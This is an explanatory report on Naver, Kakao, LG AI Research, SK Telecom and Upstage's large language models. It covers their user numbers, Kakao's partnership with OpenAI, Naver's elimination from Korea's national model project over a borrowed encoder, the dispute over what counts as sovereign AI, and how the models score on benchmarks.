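# Naver and its Korean rivals in large language models: Kakao, LG, SK Telecom and Upstage

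## The five companies, their models and their users

Naver, Kakao, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage are South Korean companies that develop large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Naver runs a search portal, Kakao a messaging app and SK Telecom a mobile network. LG AI Research is the laboratory of the industrial group LG, and Upstage is a startup. The five compete for users, business customers and state support. At home they also compete with the American company OpenAI, whose ChatGPT is the most widely used AI app in South Korea.

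A large language model, or "model" for short, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text. It writes by repeatedly computing what text is likely to come next and adding it. Training sets the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size and often appears in its name in billions, so a 4B model has about four billion. Models with more parameters are usually more capable and more expensive to run. One way to limit the cost is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the parameters, called the active parameters, for each piece of text.

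A model has open weights if its developer publishes the parameters, so that others can download and run it. For example, anyone can download Kakao's small model *kanana-2-3b-base* (2026) from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A model is trained from scratch if its parameters start as random values rather than as another developer's finished parameters. A company can train a model from scratch without publishing its parameters, or publish a model it built from another developer's open weights.

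### Naver

Naver earns most of its money from advertising, shopping and payments. The ZDNet Korea article *네이버, ‘실행’하는 AI 에이전트로 승부수…AI 팩토리 수익화 속도* (박, 2026) reports that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 rose 10.7% from a year earlier to 3.47 trillion won, but operating profit fell 20.9% because of spending on AI. Naver keeps the largest models in its HyperCLOVA X family closed and has published the weights of several small ones under the name SEED. According to *'독자 AI' 다음 수는?* (이, 2026), the parent company's AI Lab does long-term research, while the subsidiary Naver Cloud builds models for particular industries and sells them to businesses.

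The public uses this technology most directly through AI Tab, an AI search service that Naver formally launched in June 2026. It runs on a model that Naver built for search from HyperCLOVA X technology, with a size and structure chosen for quick answers and efficient processing. Naver has announced 10 million users, but it is unclear whether that means monthly users or everyone who has tried the service. Naver's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, told investors on November 12 that the share of AI Tab use leading to shopping services had nearly doubled since the early days (차, 2026, *네이버, 새 AI 에이전트 연내 출시*). Naver also wants to base its advertising fees less on clicks and more on completed transactions.

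Naver Cloud presented HyperCLOVA X SEED 4B at a military technology conference in Jeju in June 2026 as a model for drones, tactical vehicles and other places with little computing power. It handles text, images and sound together. Naver developed the vision and audio encoders itself (강, 2026, *네이버클라우드, 경량 옴니모달 모델 공개*). Encoders turn pictures and sound into a form the language model can process, and their origin matters in the Korean argument over what counts as a domestic model. In September, the science ministry chose Naver Cloud to lead the development of a model for cybersecurity.

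현 (2026) reported on June 22, in *네이버 차세대 AI 모델, '사용량 1위' 中 넘어 글로벌 주도권 잡는다*, that Naver Cloud was developing a general-purpose HyperCLOVA X model of about 500 billion parameters for the second half of the year. Naver planned to sell it on performance for the price. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, can run for hours and process a great deal of text, so the price per unit of text matters more for them than for chatbots. Naver aimed to compete with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, whose V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters. Naver had still not released the model by October 30. A Naver official told 이 only that the company was continuing to improve HyperCLOVA X and increase its parameter count.

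Naver has also promised an agent app before the end of 2026. On request, the app is meant to search for products, make bookings and handle purchases through Naver's shopping, places, reservation and payment services. It is meant to use an isolated browser for outside websites with no direct connection to Naver. Choi said that users would decide on payments and final bookings themselves, and that the app would ask for confirmation before sending an email or entering an appointment. 박 reported that the app will combine Naver's models with outside ones depending on the task, although Naver's own model will conduct the conversation with the user. The use of outside models complicates Naver's image as the champion of home-grown AI. Choi also raised the possibility of offering the app in the United States, Europe and Japan.

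### LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage

Of the five companies, these three are still in the state's national model project, and they developed their newest models through it. All three have also published the weights of earlier models in the same families.

LG AI Research is the AI laboratory of the LG group, which is best known abroad for its electronics. Its model family is called EXAONE, and it wants to develop the newest model, K-EXAONE, into an "expert" AI on a level with the leading foreign systems. Lim Woo-hyung, one of the laboratory's two heads, defended the decision to make the model much larger, saying that small models alone could hardly close the gap with the global technology companies. *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지* (안 and 서, 2026) reported his remarks in August but gave no parameter count. LG's stated aim suggests that the model is meant more for specialists and industry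 than for a mass consumer service.

SK Telecom, a mobile operator, develops the A.X family of models. The newest, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in its predecessor, A.X K1. It has more total parameters than the HyperCLOVA X model that Naver was reported to be building. SK Telecom reaches consumers through an assistant app called A. (pronounced "A-dot"), and it works with a consortium of companies and institutions that are meant to bring its model into industrial use.

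Upstage, the startup among the five, makes the Solar models. It has no messenger or phone network, and relies on the portal Daum and on partner companies to bring Solar to the public. It plans to add more Asian languages for customers abroad.

### Kakao and its deal with OpenAI

Kakao's main asset is KakaoTalk, a messenger used by nearly everyone in South Korea. It had 49.68 million monthly users there in the third quarter of 2026, according to *카카오, 3분기 매출 2조867억·영업익 2403억원* (정, 2026). Kakao also owns an online bank and the country's largest taxi-hailing app (Fortune, 2025).

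Kakao's models are called Kanana, as are several of the services built on them. The models range from 0.9 billion to 155 billion parameters. 이데일리's *카카오, 1550억개 ‘카나나’ 승부수* (2026) reported that Kakao had practically finished training the largest by early September. It is more than five times the size of the 30B model that Kakao had already published. Kakao said in January, while training was under way, that the 155B model is a mixture of experts.

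Kakao has released the weights of several smaller models. It released four Kanana-2 variants in January. In July, Kakao (2026) released four more that are small enough for smartphones, under a licence that permits commercial use. The newest release is Kanana-2-v-decide, which appeared on Hugging Face in early November. 서울신문's *카카오, AI 판단 돕는 의사결정 모델 오픈소스 공개* (2026) described it as a model that makes quick decisions for AI agents from text and images, such as how to classify a customer's enquiry or which tool to use.

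Although Kakao had its own model programme, its chief executive, Shina Chung, and OpenAI's Sam Altman announced a partnership at a press conference in Seoul on February 4, 2025. According to Kakao (2025), OpenAI's models would power Kanana, then a new AI agent service, Kakao would build OpenAI's technology into KakaoTalk and its other services, and Kakao's employees would get ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies. The two companies would also develop products together. Kakao called its approach "AI Model Orchestration", which meant choosing between its own models and outside ones for each service, and paying for the outside ones where they did the job better.

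The joint product, ChatGPT for Kakao, launched on October 28, 2025. A button at the top of KakaoTalk's chat tab opens ChatGPT, and users can share its answers in their chatrooms. They can sign in with an OpenAI or Kakao account, or try it without either. According to OpenAI's help page, the service combines Kakao's platform with OpenAI's latest models.

It differs from the ordinary ChatGPT app in having Kakao Tools, a feature that links the chatbot to Kakao's services. At launch, the linked services were maps, bookings, gifts and the music service Melon. In an example from Kakao (2025), a user asks for places near a Seoul subway station that sell croffles, a cross between croissants and waffles, and the chatbot answers with locations from KakaoMap. Users can choose whether to save their conversations and whether to allow the conversations to be used for training.

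Kakao kept extending the service in 2026. On June 16 it added a chatbot that people can call into a group or one-to-one chat by typing "@ChatGPT". The chatbot takes text prompts and can generate images. Kakao released a version for KakaoTalk on the PC in July (박, 2026, *PC 카카오톡에서도 '챗GPT 포 카톡' 된다*).

Kakao (2026) counted more than 11 million cumulative subscribers to ChatGPT in KakaoTalk as of May. Chung put the second-quarter total at about 13 million, according to *카카오 "카카오톡에서 쓰는 챗GPT 누적 가입자 1300만명"* (정, 2026). These totals include everyone who ever signed up, even those who have stopped using the service. On the August earnings call, Chung said that use now mattered more than the number of sign-ups. As evidence of use, Chung cited an average of more than six messages a day per user and an average stay of eight minutes. Without the number of active users, these averages don't show how large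 the service is.

Kanana handles tasks that depend on a user's own chats and phone. In KakaoTalk, it reads the context of a conversation and offers useful information before the user asks. 유 (2026), in *카카오톡 AI가 먼저 말을 건다···챗GPT와 다른 길 가는 '카나나'*, contrasted this with ChatGPT in September. Lee (2026), in *Kakao unveils Kanana Space as KakaoTalk expands into AI interface*, wrote that a two-finger swipe anywhere in KakaoTalk opens Kakao's next assistant, Kanana Space, which can find information in old conversations, organise unread messages, manage schedules and change settings. Kakao plans to let it order goods, send gifts and transfer money later.

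정 (2026) explained in *"15년간 세상 연결한 카톡, AI로 확장"* that small models on the phone will handle simple requests and larger models will handle harder ones. For the phone, Kakao has developed Kanana-o, which works with text, speech and images. 변 (2026), in *카카오, 온디바이스용 '카나나-o' 모델 확보*, expects it to appear in Kanana Space. Privacy and speed are also reasons for Kakao to keep this work on the device, but cost is the reason given most plainly. According to 이데일리, the 155B model is meant to reduce Kakao's dependence on outside AI and the cost of serving users.

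The two assistants' functions overlap. ChatGPT for Kakao can already use the gift and booking services through Kakao Tools, and Kanana Space will search the web and is due to send gifts too. If Kanana Space works as Kakao intends, people will be able to do some of the same tasks in KakaoTalk with either assistant, though only ChatGPT for Kakao depends on OpenAI.

By November, Kakao had shifted its emphasis to its own services. The AI strategy Chung set out on November 5 centred on Kanana Space, which was due to begin a trial in December for people who had signed up in advance. The strategy also included Kanvas, a PC tool for building teams of agents, and a service called AI for All, for which 변 (2026), in *카카오, '모두의 AI' 연내 출시…MAU 500만명 목표*, reported a target of five million monthly users. 박 (2026), in *카카오, AI 전략 새판…2028년 손익분기점 달성 목표*, summarised the plan without mentioning ChatGPT for Kakao.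 There is no sign that either company has ended the partnership, and in August Chung was still promising better image generation and chatbot functions for the second half of the year. The deal began as Kakao's way to catch up in AI, but it probably survives as one service among several.

It is unclear whether Kakao can make the shift profitable. Its AI services lost about 64 billion won in the third quarter, more than in the quarter before. Kakao aims for 10 million monthly AI users by the end of 2026 and for break-even in 2028. Chung admitted to investors that the services had spread more slowly than the market had hoped, according to 정 (2026), in *카카오 "더 속도감 있게 AI 서비스 확대"*. Chung argued for patience on the grounds that rival agents must first connect to a user's email, calendar or messenger to learn anything about them, while Kakao already has years of conversations and relationships on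 KakaoTalk. That is an advantage if users agree to let an assistant read their chats. Kakao has not yet tested its new assistant with the public.

### Who has the users

The best recent comparison comes from Mobile Index, a service of the Korean data company IGAWorks that estimates how many people use each app. *챗GPT, 한국서 1800만명 넘게 쓴다…이용시간도 2배 급증* (이, 2026) reports the service's figures for October 2026, when ChatGPT had 18.76 million monthly users in Korea, 43.8% more than a year before. The average user spent 163 minutes in the app that month, up from 110. Over the same period, Anthropic's Claude rose from seventh place to second, with about 15 times as many users as in October 2025, while SK Telecom's A. lost 42.5% of its users.

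The table sets these figures beside the ones that Naver and Kakao have announced for their own services.

| Service | Number | What it counts | Who counted, and when | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT app | 18.76 million | Monthly app users | Mobile Index, October 2026 | 이 |
| Claude app | about 2.1 million | Monthly app users | Mobile Index, October 2026 | 이 |
| SK Telecom's A. | about 1.07 million | Monthly app users | Mobile Index, October 2026 | 이 |
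| Perplexity, an AI search app | about 0.57 million | Monthly app users | Mobile Index, October 2026 | 이 |
| ChatGPT for Kakao | about 13 million | Cumulative sign-ups | Kakao, second quarter of 2026 | 정 |
| Naver's AI Tab | 10 million | Users, period unclear | Naver, 2026 | 이 |

Only the first four rows are comparable. Google's Gemini is missing because 이 gave no number for it. Mobile Index warned that its count probably misses some Gemini use, since people can also reach Gemini through the Google app. The count also excludes use on the web.

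Those gaps matter most for Naver and Kakao, which put their assistants inside products people already use. Somebody who asks AI Tab a question on Naver's website, or ChatGPT a question inside KakaoTalk, may never open one of the separate AI apps that Mobile Index counts. The ranking is good evidence that A. is losing ground as a standalone app and that ChatGPT dominates its category. It does not show whether AI Tab has more regular users than Claude, or how many of ChatGPT for Kakao's 13 million sign-ups are active.

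Mobile Index also found that about 91% of the people who used any of the AI apps it tracks in October used ChatGPT, up from about 84% a year earlier. These percentages are not market shares, because many people used more than one app and the total for all the apps can be well over 100%.

There is less data on business use. Kim Kyoung-hoon, the head of OpenAI Korea, said in September that the number of people using ChatGPT Enterprise in the country had grown 28-fold in a year, according to 안 (2026), in *오픈AI코리아 총괄 "韓 기업용 챗GPT 이용자 1년 새 28배 늘어"*. Kim gave no starting figure, so the total could still be small. The named customers are more informative. Samsung Electronics uses ChatGPT in research, marketing, sales and production management, which Kim called one of the largest deployments in the world, and about 50,000 students and staff at Seoul National University have access to OpenAI's tools.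 OpenAI also stores business customers' data in Korea and is preparing to run its models there, which would weaken one of the arguments for buying from a domestic supplier.

No public source counts the five Korean companies' business or government customers in a comparable way. The largest contract Naver announced in November is worth about 2 trillion won, but the customer is an American AI company buying computing capacity, so the deal doesn't measure demand for HyperCLOVA X. On OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to models from many companies, 현 found that six of the ten most used models in a week of June 2026 were Chinese and none were Korean.

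No single "market share" figure ranks the five companies. App users are the people who open an app in a given month. Search share is the portion of searches made through one search engine. Naver's strong position in search helps it bring users to AI Tab, but search share doesn't measure how many of them want AI answers. Model revenue is what customers pay to use a model, and it is hard to find in the companies' accounts. Naver reports its sales under its main platform, financial services and global business, so income from HyperCLOVA X is included in larger totals. The figure Kakao gives for AI services is an operating loss rather than revenue.

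## Naver's elimination and the dispute over what counts as Korean-made

The Korean science ministry launched the national model project in June 2025 as a staged contest to select and fund domestic foundation models. These are large general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The ministry wanted models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The ministry first chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI, which belongs to a games group. It planned to drop the weakest team at each stage until two were left.

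Kakao and the telecom company KT also applied, but neither passed the presentations that decided who could enter (박, August 2026). The five successful teams received data and graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train models. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, later put the support at about 1,000 GPUs per company (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*).

### The January 2026 evaluation

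The ministry announced the first results on January 15, 2026. Digital Today reported that benchmarks were worth 40 points, an assessment by ten outside experts 35 and an assessment by users 25. The experts read each team's technical report and the log files from its training, partly to check whether the team had developed the model itself. The 49 users, who had experience of AI and included heads of startups, tried websites that ran on the models and judged how useful the models were and how much they cost to run.

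LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7, and got full marks from the users, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). The ministry published only the best scores and the averages, so Naver's total is unknown. It did disclose that Naver was among the top four. NC AI was the only team outside the top four, and under the original plan it would have been the only one eliminated. The ministry eliminated Naver as well, because its model did not count as independent.

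The model was HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, and Venture Square traced the problem to its vision encoder, which came from Qwen, the open model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. The encoder is a small model that divides a picture into patches and turns them into lists of numbers, which the language model processes much as it processes words. The language model writes the answer, but all its information about the picture comes through the encoder.

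Lee (2026), in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*, reported on January 7 that Naver had acknowledged using Alibaba's encoder. An analysis had found a cosine similarity of 99.51% between Naver's encoder and Alibaba's. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and encoders that started from different random values would not normally end up so close. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister for science, said that Naver had openly disclosed the borrowing in its technical report, including for the audio encoder.

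Ryu explained the decision at a briefing, and Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) published a transcript. Teams could use foreign open-source technology, and Ryu called external encoders a common approach. But a team had to reset the parameters and train them itself. Ryu said teams should not be "free-riding on someone else's training experience". Naver had frozen the encoders' parameters, so its own training never changed them.

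Naver replied that it had encoders of its own and that the borrowed part was only a small share of the model. The reply came after the evaluation had closed, so the ministry did not consider it. The argument about size has some force, since the ministry did not object to the language model itself, which is the main component. Naver's claim to have its own encoders is a weaker defense, because if it had a usable one, it could have submitted it. Naver has since built its own encoders for SEED 4B, including the vision encoder HyperCLOVA X CLIP, which it presented in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026).

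It is less clear that Naver could have known how strictly the ministry would apply the rule. The project notice asked for a domestic model whose developer had done everything from design to pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Whether one frozen component disqualified the whole model was a matter of interpretation. According to Ryu, Naver never asked. Ryu also promised more specific standards for the next round, with scores that would depend on how much of the training a team had done itself. In that round the ministry kept a minimum check on independence and raised the points for independence and usefulness from 10 to 15, according to *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026).

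Other teams also faced accusations of copying from open-source models, and a reporter asked Ryu whether the ministry had held them to the same standard. Ryu said the ministry had checked all the other teams' technical reports and that those teams had designed and trained their models themselves. Upstage and SK Telecom had been criticized for how they credited other people's work, but the experts considered this an ethical shortcoming and no reason to fail them. In effect, the ministry allowed teams to borrow code and ideas, preferably with proper credit, but not trained parameters.

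With two teams gone, the ministry had a place to fill and invited any capable company to apply, including Naver and NC AI. It promised the newcomer the same GPUs and total time as the other teams, and said the January result would not count against a returning team. Naver accepted the decision and said it would not reapply. Within days, Kakao and NC AI had also ruled out applying, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). Many in the industry thought the risk of another attempt outweighed the benefit, because a company that failed twice in public could look incapable to its customers. The startup Motif Technologies took the place but lost it in the second round in August.

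### Which parts have to be Korean

The dispute over the encoder was also about what counts as sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can build, run and control without depending on foreign suppliers. The ministry judged independence on technical, political and ethical grounds. On technical grounds, it asked whether the team had designed and trained the model. On political grounds, it asked whether Korea could keep developing and using the model in any situation, without foreign licence terms or interference. On ethical grounds, it asked whether the team had respected licences and disclosed its sources.

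A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Alibaba's encoder came without restrictive licence terms and Naver had its own copy, so Alibaba could hardly have taken it away. Bizhankook reported that Naver had failed the criterion of freedom from outside control, but Ryu's explanation at the briefing was about training. By his account, Naver fell short because it had not shown it could make the encoder itself.

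SK Telecom's A.X K2, which got through the second round, shows how much foreign technology a model can contain and still qualify. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company built the model.

A.X K2 is a mixture-of-experts model with 33 billion active parameters. SK Telecom trained the whole model from scratch, so it counts as Korean by the ministry's main criterion.

The architecture of A.X K2, meaning how its parameters work together, is partly Chinese. Like nearly all language models, A.X K2 uses attention, a mechanism that weighs the earlier parts of a text to work out what should come next. Ordinary attention compares every new token (a word or piece of a word) with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long documents. To reduce this, SK Telecom adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention. A small component called the indexer quickly scores the earlier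 tokens and picks the 2,048 that seem most relevant, and the model applies attention only to those, which make up 1.6% of a 128,000-token text.

SK Telecom made its own changes to DeepSeek's method. DeepSeek trains the indexer to imitate full attention before letting it select, but SK Telecom trained the indexer on its own selections from the start, which took much less compute and made little difference to quality. SK Telecom also combined the method with a gate, which adjusts the output of attention and makes training more stable. Building on published methods is normal engineering practice, and DeepSeek can't withdraw a method it has published. But "self-developed architecture" here means a design that SK Telecom put together and modified, with important parts from abroad.

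The training data are even more foreign. SK Telecom assembled about 9.1 trillion tokens of English web text, and the largest single source was Nemotron-CC, a collection published by the American chip company Nvidia. SK Telecom's own crawl supplied about 1.4 trillion tokens of Korean web text. After filtering, the company used about 3.9 trillion unique tokens of the English text and 1.2 trillion of the Korean. It also took computer code from an Nvidia collection and used other developers' open models, along with its own, to generate new training text. A model trained on such text acquires some of the other models' knowledge, even though it contains none of their parameters. The ministry's ban on finished parameters does not cover this kind of borrowing.

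The model was pre-trained on American chips, using 512 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs for about 70 days. For the previous model, A.X K1, the company had planned about 75 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's older H200 chips (SK Telecom, *A.X K1 Technical Report*, 2026). The chips are the foreign part Korea could least easily do without. SK Telecom can keep its copy of a dataset and go on using a published method, but it needs more chips to train a larger model, and an American export ban or a shortage could stop it from getting them.

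A.X K2's best claim to be sovereign is SK Telecom's control of the finished service. SK Telecom holds the parameters, has published them and runs its own data centres, so no foreign company can change the model, raise its price or cut off Korean users. The company's stated aim is also narrower than "sovereign" suggests. It wants to reduce reliance on foreign proprietary systems, which customers can reach only through their owners. A.X K2 serves that aim even though it uses Nvidia's chips and DeepSeek's method.

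Naver has meanwhile moved closer to Nvidia. In July 2026 it announced that it was developing its HyperCLOVA X models "to be based on" Nemotron 3 Ultra, one of Nvidia's open models. It was also the first Korean company to join the Nemotron Coalition, in which Nvidia develops open models with outside organisations. Jonathan Cohen, an Nvidia vice president, said in Seoul on November 9 that Naver shares training data, tasks and training environments with the coalition (권, 2026, *엔비디아 부사장 "네이버와 한국 특화 AI 개발"*). In return, Naver uses Nemotron's training technology, software and datasets in HyperCLOVA X and adds Korean and company data.

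Those descriptions don't settle the decisive question of where the model's initial parameters come from. If Naver starts from random parameters and uses Nvidia's data and methods, it is doing much the same as SK Telecom. If it starts from Nemotron's finished parameters, the result is a derivative model under the ministry's definition, and Naver is borrowing far more than one encoder. "Based on" suggests that Naver starts from Nemotron's parameters, while Cohen's account fits either case. Naver would control the service in both cases, because it can run an open model on its own machines. Businesses that mainly want their data to stay in Korea may not care where the parameters came from.

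The ministry found that LG and Upstage designed and trained their models themselves. Its finding doesn't cover the origin of their chips or of all their data, so it is stronger evidence that the companies built the models than that they are independent of foreign suppliers. Kakao left the contest before experts inspected training logs, so the project made no such finding about its Kanana models.

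Kakao has found another way to get state support through AI for All, a free public chatbot and agent service that it is preparing to launch. On August 28, the ministry chose three groups for the service, led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. Naver did not apply. At least 50% of the models in the service must be domestic models that meet the national project's standard, at least 30% must be domestic models from other companies, and no more than 20% may be foreign, according to 서 (2026), in *이통3사·카카오 '모두의 AI' 출사표⋯네이버는 불참*.

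Models from outside the national project can also meet the standard, so Kakao may use its own. Kakao's group also includes LG AI Research, which gives it access to a model that has already passed, and FuriosaAI, a Korean AI chip designer. Upstage joined KT's group (서, 2026, *'모두의 AI' SKT·KT·카카오 등 6곳 출사표*). Even here, the state helped with Nvidia chips, setting aside 512 B200s for the winners.

### Two state programmes

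LG, SK Telecom and Upstage are now preparing for the third evaluation, after which the ministry plans to name two finalists in February 2027. By then the project may no longer be the state's main effort in AI. In August, officials were already sceptical about dividing GPUs among several teams, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models* (2026). Bae said the same month that the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". When reports in late September suggested the ministry might cancel the last evaluation, Bae promised on Facebook to complete it.

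The ministry has added a separate frontier programme worth 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), due to begin in March 2027. Nam (2026) reported in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that about 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won would pay for training data. The state would take a stake in the work instead of giving a grant, and the companies would also have to bring in private money.

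Bae told parliament on October 23 that the ministry had first considered giving this work to the two finalists. But that would have raised their support from about 1,000 GPUs each to 10,000 or more, and the ministry feared accusations of favouritism, so it decided on an open call.

Bae argues for keeping both programmes because they meet different needs. Industry doesn't always need the largest model, and often does better with one that suits its budget, speed and security requirements. The frontier programme is for harder scientific problems and for defence against cyberattacks, which became more urgent for the government after Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared. In *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026), Ryu called it unrealistic to compete as equals with the richest American companies, but said a model close to the best Chinese ones was an achievable goal.

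Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the national project and the new frontier model programme can coexist. Once a Korean frontier model exists, companies and public bodies will probably prefer it to the winners of the older contest, Lee Seong-yeob says in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University pointed out that the national project was also originally meant to produce a frontier model. Choi wants the government to say what the new programme should achieve and to avoid paying twice for the same datasets.

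Choi's objection is hard to answer. The 95% target makes sense only if the goal is to catch up with the leaders. If the project's purpose is now to supply industry with affordable, specialised models, the ministry has reason to continue it, but also to change what it rewards. So far the contest has weighted general benchmarks heavily, and SK Telecom and LG have responded with larger models.

Others object to how the ministry has handled the new programme. Opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha warned that a venture with 5 trillion won of public money and 11 trillion of private money could give a few companies exclusive privileges, and that the government might press businesses to invest. In mid-October, 유 (2026) complained in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에* that companies still didn't know how the ministry would choose among them or what they stood to gain.

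The funding is not entirely settled either. It was to come through a new Future Response Fund, according to Edaily's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026). Parliament approved the fund with the 2027 budget on December 2 but cut its planned spending from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion (조, 2026, *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안*). It is unclear whether this reduced the frontier programme's share.

The ministry had planned to invite applications as soon as the budget passed and to choose the recipients around February, according to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026). Ryu wants companies outside the national project to have a fair chance, although the two finalists may get some form of preference. Naver and Kakao could therefore apply, but there is no sign yet that either will. Naver's prospects would depend partly on whether the ministry carries over the rule about training from scratch,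 because a HyperCLOVA X that started from Nemotron's parameters would fail it.

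## How the models score

The national model project's August 2026 evaluation is the closest thing to a common test of the Korean models. LG, SK Telecom, Upstage and the startup Motif Technologies took part, but Naver had left the project by then and Kakao had never got in. Most other scores come from the companies themselves, which choose the tests and the rival models they compare theirs with.

### Motif's elimination in August

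As in January, the science ministry combined scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, with the judgements of experts and users. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reported these results for the four teams:

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Average | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
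| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

A different team came first in each part. The ministry eliminated Motif, even though Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one number. That score put it tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China.

*독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'* (서, 2026) lists the nine tests behind the August scores. They cover office work, customer service at a bank, coding, science and long documents, and one checks how often a model makes up facts. None tests Korean. The table shows the scores along with the models' sizes, which are from *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* (서, 2026).

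| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Index score, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 (size of the beta version) | 314 billion | 13 billion | 47 |
| Upstage's Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 15 billion | 37 |
| SK Telecom's A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 35 |
| LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion | 37 billion | 31 |

The two startups beat the two large companies (정, 2026, *'독파모' 글로벌 성능 평가서 모티프·업스테이지 1·2위*), and their models were much smaller.

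The index counted for only 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and a test by a state body, the National Information Society Agency, counted for the other 15. The ministry planned to convert the index scores into points. If the conversion was proportional, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth four points out of 100. A team could lose more than that by coming last with both the experts and the users, where the gaps add up to 7.4 points.

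Vice minister Ryu said Motif had outstanding technology but did somewhat worse than the others on usability and applicability, which counted heavily. The ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management. It praised A.X K2 for its mathematics and Korean, and SK Telecom for using the model commercially on a large scale. Upstage got credit for building Solar into the portal Daum and working with the chip designer FuriosaAI.

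Much of that praise is for customers and partners rather than for the models. Rewarding these makes sense if the aim is to get Korean AI into use, but a newcomer like Motif is bound to have fewer of them. The choice fits less well with the project's original target of 95% of the leading models' performance. *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)* (안, 2026) reports that a ministry official said Motif had come close to the biggest technology companies on hard agent and coding benchmarks.

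The index may also be unreliable. Someone in the industry told 서 that developers can optimise a model for particular tests, and that it may then do less well in real use. 서 reported no evidence that Motif had done this.

### The gap to the leading models

By late October, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was fourth on the index with 55 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 53, according to 송 (2026), in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*. Motif's August score of 47 is not comparable with these scores because Artificial Analysis overhauled the index in early September and changed its scale. George Cameron, co-founder of Artificial Analysis, told 장 (2026), in *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*, that the overhaul had nothing to do with Motif's elimination.

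A model's score can change a lot between versions of the scale. In January, The Korea Times (2026) reported a score of 32 for LG's first K-EXAONE, but Artificial Analysis has since listed the same model at 14. K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 31 in August, which would make it slightly worse than its predecessor if the versions of the scale were comparable. In LG's own tests, however, the newer model did better, averaging 70.1 across 24 benchmarks against 63.3 for the older one, as The Korea Times reported in July.

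The one rough clue to LG's position on the newer scale comes from Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models. Its page *K-EXAONE 2.0* lists LG's model at 7.6. That figure is probably on the newer scale, because the page includes Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test that Artificial Analysis uses in its newer listings. If so, K-EXAONE 2.0 scores about a seventh as high as Kimi K3.1 Pro. This is a second-hand number for a single model, but it seems inconsistent with LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, which calls the model "broadly competitive with leading open-weight models".

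### What the companies measured themselves

SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* compares A.X K2 with six open-weight models, five Chinese and one from Nvidia. A.X K2's best results are in Korean and mathematics. It scored 80.5 on KMMLU-Pro, which uses questions from Korea's professional licensing exams, against 78.8 for the runner-up, DeepSeek V4 Flash. It also led on CLIcK, a test of Korean culture and language. On KoBALT, which tests knowledge of the Korean language, it came second to DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 73.0 against 75.3.

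A.X K2's lead in mathematics is partly due to rounding and luck. It scored 97.1 on AIME26, an American school competition, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 96.7. The competition has 30 problems and SK Telecom ran each one eight times, so the gap is one answer out of 240. Apex, a set of 12 competition problems that the best models of 2025 could not solve, is better evidence. A.X K2 scored 45.8 on it, and the next-best model scored 28.1.

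A.X K2 does much worse at long practical tasks on a computer. It scored 36.0 on Terminal Bench, where a model completes jobs by typing commands. That was the lowest score in the comparison, and Kimi-K2.6 had the highest with 65.9. SK Telecom says it did only limited training for agent tasks, but A.X K2 still came first on a test of customer service for a telecom company, with 98.0.

The choice of questions can also change the ranking. SK Telecom removed 87 questions containing Chinese characters from LongBench v2, a test on long documents, because its creators had described it as English-only. A.X K2 then moved from third to second among four models and was the only one whose score went up. SK Telecom published both sets of results.

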